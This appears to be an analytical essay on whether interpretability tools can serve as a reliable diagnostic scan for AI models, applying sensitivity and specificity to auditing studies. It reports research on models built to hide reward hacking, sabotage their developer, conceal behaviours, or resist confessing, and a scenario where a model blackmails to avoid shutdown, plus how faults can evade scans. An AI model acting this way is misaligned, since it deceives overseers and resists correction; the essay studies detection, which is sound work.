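Amodei's long-run aim is a "brain scan" for models, a checkup likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He argued that talking to a model is an unreliable way to detect deceit, like asking people whether they are terrorists. But a checkup covers models that have shown no sign of a fault. If most of them don't have one, false alarms can easily outnumber true ones.

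Suppose 1 percent of models have a serious hidden fault, and a scan has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. For 10,000 models, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound models | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 percent, would be true. If p is the share of models with the fault, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then

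share of alarms that are true = s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p))

For half of the alarms to be true, the specificity would have to be about 99.1 percent. No developer has 10,000 models to scan, but the same calculation applies to a single model. An alarm would raise the probability of a fault from 1 percent to 15 percent, which would justify investigating further but not concluding that the model is dangerous.

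Alarms are much more informative when there is already reason to suspect a model. If half of the scanned models were faulty, about 95 percent of the alarms would be correct. Researchers are closer to this situation when they investigate something a model has already done. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had invested significantly in such investigations, including some of recent cybersecurity incidents, and that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A tool that raises too many false alarms for routine checkups could still be useful in them.

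### Why a clean scan may settle little

In the table, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. That drop depends on the scan catching nine faults in ten. If the scan covered only a fifth of the places where a fault could be, and caught nine in ten of the faults there, its sensitivity would be 18 percent. A clean result would then lower the probability only from 1 percent to about 0.9 percent.

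Nobody knows the corresponding figure for sparse dictionaries, whose reconstruction errors could hide a fault. A more basic difficulty is that SAEs and attribution graphs show a model only while it processes a particular text, whereas a structural MRI scan can show a tumour regardless of what the patient is thinking. The AI tools are more like an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity and can miss an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes, so doctors often ask patients with this problem to wear a recorder for a day or longer.

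A model that misbehaves only on rare prompts may show nothing unusual on any prompt the auditors try. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that some forms of misalignment appear only in certain contexts and are harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

Amodei also compared scanning a model to the way a doctor does an MRI, prescribes a drug, and does another MRI to see how the treatment is going. For a model, the second scan is less trustworthy than the first, because retraining can remove the sign of a fault without removing the fault. If a scan correctly identifies 100 faulty models, and retraining fixes 80 of them but only hides the fault in the other 20, the second scan would show no fault in any of the 100.

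Something similar seems to happen when developers train models to forget dangerous knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Their evidence came partly from examining neurons, so looking inside a model can also reveal that knowledge remains when it seems to have been removed.

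### Known faults and unknown ones

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAEs lower priority after disappointing results. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) report in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that SAEs did worse than a simple baseline when the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two larger evaluations that found much the same thing. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task, they trained one classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and another on SAE features computed from those activations. The features added no predictive power, even when training examples were scarce,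 unbalanced or partly mislabelled. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts with Gemma 2 2B, and four other methods beat the SAE, including asking a language model whether the text contained the concept.

Peng and colleagues' suggested explanation is that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a classifier that uses only the reconstruction has less to work with. The simplest way to avoid this practical drawback of reconstruction error is to skip the SAE.

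Peng and colleagues mainly defended SAEs, though. They argued that in all the negative results, researchers had named the concept in advance, and that SAEs do better when nobody knows which concepts to look for, because SAEs produce a list of candidates. For example, Movva and colleagues used SAE features to find what predicts how many readers engage with a news headline, without starting from a hypothesis. Peng and colleagues put the case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same category, because those researchers also had not specified the concepts in advance.

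This is a strong defence of SAEs as research tools, but it supports the MRI comparison less well. Doctors mostly use scans to look for diseases they can already name. When developers can name a fault and have examples of it, a classifier trained directly on activations will usually detect it better than an SAE. An SAE might reveal other faults, but nobody can measure how sensitive it is to faults no one has identified. Researchers have partly addressed this problem by planting faults in models and asking auditors to find them without knowing what they are.

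### Searching for planted faults

In the best-known exercise of this kind, in early 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. Amodei reported that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively.

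The exercise shows that auditors with access to a model's internals can find a hidden objective. It is weak evidence about SAEs in particular, because the successful teams could also search the model's training data. Four teams and one faulty model are too few to give a useful estimate of sensitivity, and the exercise could not measure specificity because it included no sound model.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested harmless models as well as models trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. With so few models, an audit that caught only 40 percent of saboteurs would still catch all three about 6 percent of the time, and one that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would clear both about a quarter of the time.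 To show with 95 percent confidence that it catches more than 90 percent of saboteurs, an audit would have to catch 29 in a row.

The three saboteurs were also easy cases, because they had not been trained to hide what they were doing. This creates what medical researchers call spectrum bias, in which a test looks better because the sick patients in the trial are very sick. Treutlein and colleagues therefore limited their conclusion to whether the audit would detect a current Claude model that was overtly sabotaging the company.

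In *AuditBench*, the largest comparison of tools, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism about AI regulation. The researchers planted each one in two ways, by training on sample conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and then used a milder or a stronger method to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models.

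An automated investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which did not use the model's internals, raised this to 58 percent. With this tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings, the target model continued them as plain text, and the investigator received the results.

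SAEs provided little benefit for any type of model. Five tools that read or changed activations, including SAEs, raised the investigator's success rate on average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing. For models with the stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Some tools distracted the investigator from questions that would have worked.

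SAEs did help in one case. With conversation alone, the investigator identified one model's scepticism about regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. But with each of two prompting tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested only part of what an SAE can do. They used one layer, 50 general prompts and a fairly small investigator, and they expected more capable agents to make better use of such tools. On the other hand, the planted behaviours may have been unusually easy to find, because training a model narrowly on a single behaviour may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually. The success rates are also a generous measure of sensitivity, because the investigator had to name ten possible faults every time. It could never declare a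 model sound, so the benchmark cannot measure how often it would raise a false alarm.

### Reading the scan

A scan can contain a sign of a problem that the person reading it does not recognize. This happened with one AuditBench model, which had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The SAE picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, which were a relevant clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

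Diagnosis is difficult partly because similar-looking features can have different effects, as with the two features for "green". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the source of that example, also describes a test with ten groups of three to five such features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a certain prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. A score of 0 would mean that it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most strongly activated each feature. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw two other kinds of information, chiefly each feature's connections to later features.

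In the same update, researchers placed Claude Haiku 4.5 in a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, and strengthened several features related to desperation one at a time. Only one of them made the model commit blackmail. An auditor who saw only that a "desperation" feature was active would not know whether it was connected to acting desperately or just to discussing desperation.

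Newer tools avoid labeling single features, with mixed results. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one language model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that description. When agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, those with this tool outperformed the alternatives and could succeed even without the training data that had helped the teams in 2025.

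Three months later, in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help to explain unexpected behaviour. They edited prompts to see which changes would alter a model's behaviour, and asked agents to predict the outcomes. Agents with the tools predicted no better than agents that only read the conversation. Both results may be right, since finding a planted fault and predicting the effect of an edit are different tasks, so a developer could not assume that a tool that is good at one would be good at the other.

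### Release reports and the 2027 goal

Despite these uncertainties, Anthropic has used interpretability to check new models. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to find cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and someone reading only its answers could easily miss that recognition. The researchers checked the finding with other methods.

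In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments, and that all recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models, included interpretability evidence. This evidence resembles a doctor's case reports, which can show that a method finds real problems but not how many it misses. The company also decides which findings to publish. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's acknowledgement in a September 2026 essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

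Amodei's 2025 essay set a more ambitious standard. He wrote that Anthropic was aiming for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, several years before the date by which he expected a true MRI for AI. This would be incomplete as a medical standard because, although "most" implies a sensitivity above 50 percent, Amodei did not specify which problems to count or how many false alarms would be acceptable.

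Anthropic later set a goal that was easier to check. A May 2026 version of its roadmap called for systematic assessments by October 1 that would draw on interpretability, with exercises on intentionally misaligned models to validate the methods. In the October update, the company wrote that it had run such exercises, though less extensively than intended, and was retiring the goal in its current form while it considered which alignment goals work best. The remaining dated goals in the public roadmap concern security, misuse, monitoring of the company's own AI development, and policy, and none sets a date for reliable detection.

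Lindsey's December 2026 update on the interpretability team's priorities fits a narrower ambition, but his reasons for the change make detecting faults more urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so developers may catch fewer faults by reading it. AuditBench suggests that SAEs, at least as its investigator used them, are far from meeting the 2027 goal. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic's combined methods could meet it, because the company has not published their sensitivity and specificity for a broad set of faults.

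### Whether a reliable scan is possible

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that reverse-engineering a model can ever produce a diagnostic scan. They argue that a model's abilities depend on a file measured in terabytes, and that researchers should not expect to compress that file into an explanation a person could hold in mind. A shorter explanation would leave out unusual cases, where many dangers arise. They also point to a decade of methods that seemed promising and then disappointed. In a 2023 study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, for example, researchers spent months identifying the parts involved in one task, and those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

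The argument about compression counts more against fully understanding a model than against diagnosing it. A radiologist can find a tumour without being able to explain how the patient thinks, and a scan for one fault can ignore most of a model's terabytes. The argument about unusual cases also applies to diagnosis, because a scan would have to find faults that appear only on rare prompts. The May 2025 judgement that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent" now looks too harsh, given what auditors have since found inside models before release.

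Hendrycks and Hiscott used the MRI comparison to argue for studying broad patterns of activity in models instead of individual parts. They observed that MRI can show which areas of the brain are involved in a task but cannot trace thoughts neuron by neuron, a description that fits functional MRI. They recommended representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks helped develop, which finds and changes such patterns.

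More optimistic researchers think a model's parts are easier to read than the critics assume. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* cites researchers' complete access to a model's weights and activations, but access was never the main obstacle. Cammarata thinks most neurons are already readable, which makes him far more hopeful about the field than he used to be. Even if he is right, readable parts do not necessarily make a good test. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

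Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, took a position between the two in his 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to show with high confidence that an advanced model is not deceptive, but that interpretability is still useful as one of several layers of evidence. His team's later plan, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, calls for measuring progress by empirical results on practical problems. An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog recommends a similar approach, which it calls "putting up bumpers" after the barriers that keep bowling balls out of the gutter, with interpretability audits as one of many largely independent safeguards.

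The more independent the layers are, the more they help. If two checks each miss 30 percent of faulty models, 9 percent pass both when the misses are unrelated, but 30 percent do when both checks miss the same models. Interpretability could be a valuable second layer even with mediocre sensitivity, because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test might pass a behavioural check but fail a check of its activations. Anthropic's Risk Report treats its audit as one layer among several. It gives four grounds for arguing that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed: the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, and two arguments about training.

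This position fits the evidence better than either expecting such a scan to arrive or dismissing the field. It also gives up much of what "MRI for AI" suggests, because it offers auditors one layer of evidence to weigh against others, not a test that can clear a model on its own. It leaves open how to know whether an audit has caught everything, a problem Anthropic raised in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) after its audit of Claude Opus 4. One of the agents in that work found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but nobody can calculate such a fraction for faults that arise on their own.

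### What a law could ask for

Amodei opposed a legal requirement to scan models, at least for the time being, because it was not clear what companies should be required to do. The medical comparison supports him. A regulator can require a hospital to use a test with a known error rate for a defined disease. But a law requiring an "AI MRI" would have to leave open which faults to look for and what counts as passing, so a company could comply by running a tool that finds almost nothing.

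He proposed that governments instead require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see which were acting more responsibly. These disclosures would be much more informative with results from models with planted faults and from sound models, because a report that a scan found nothing means little without the scan's error rates.
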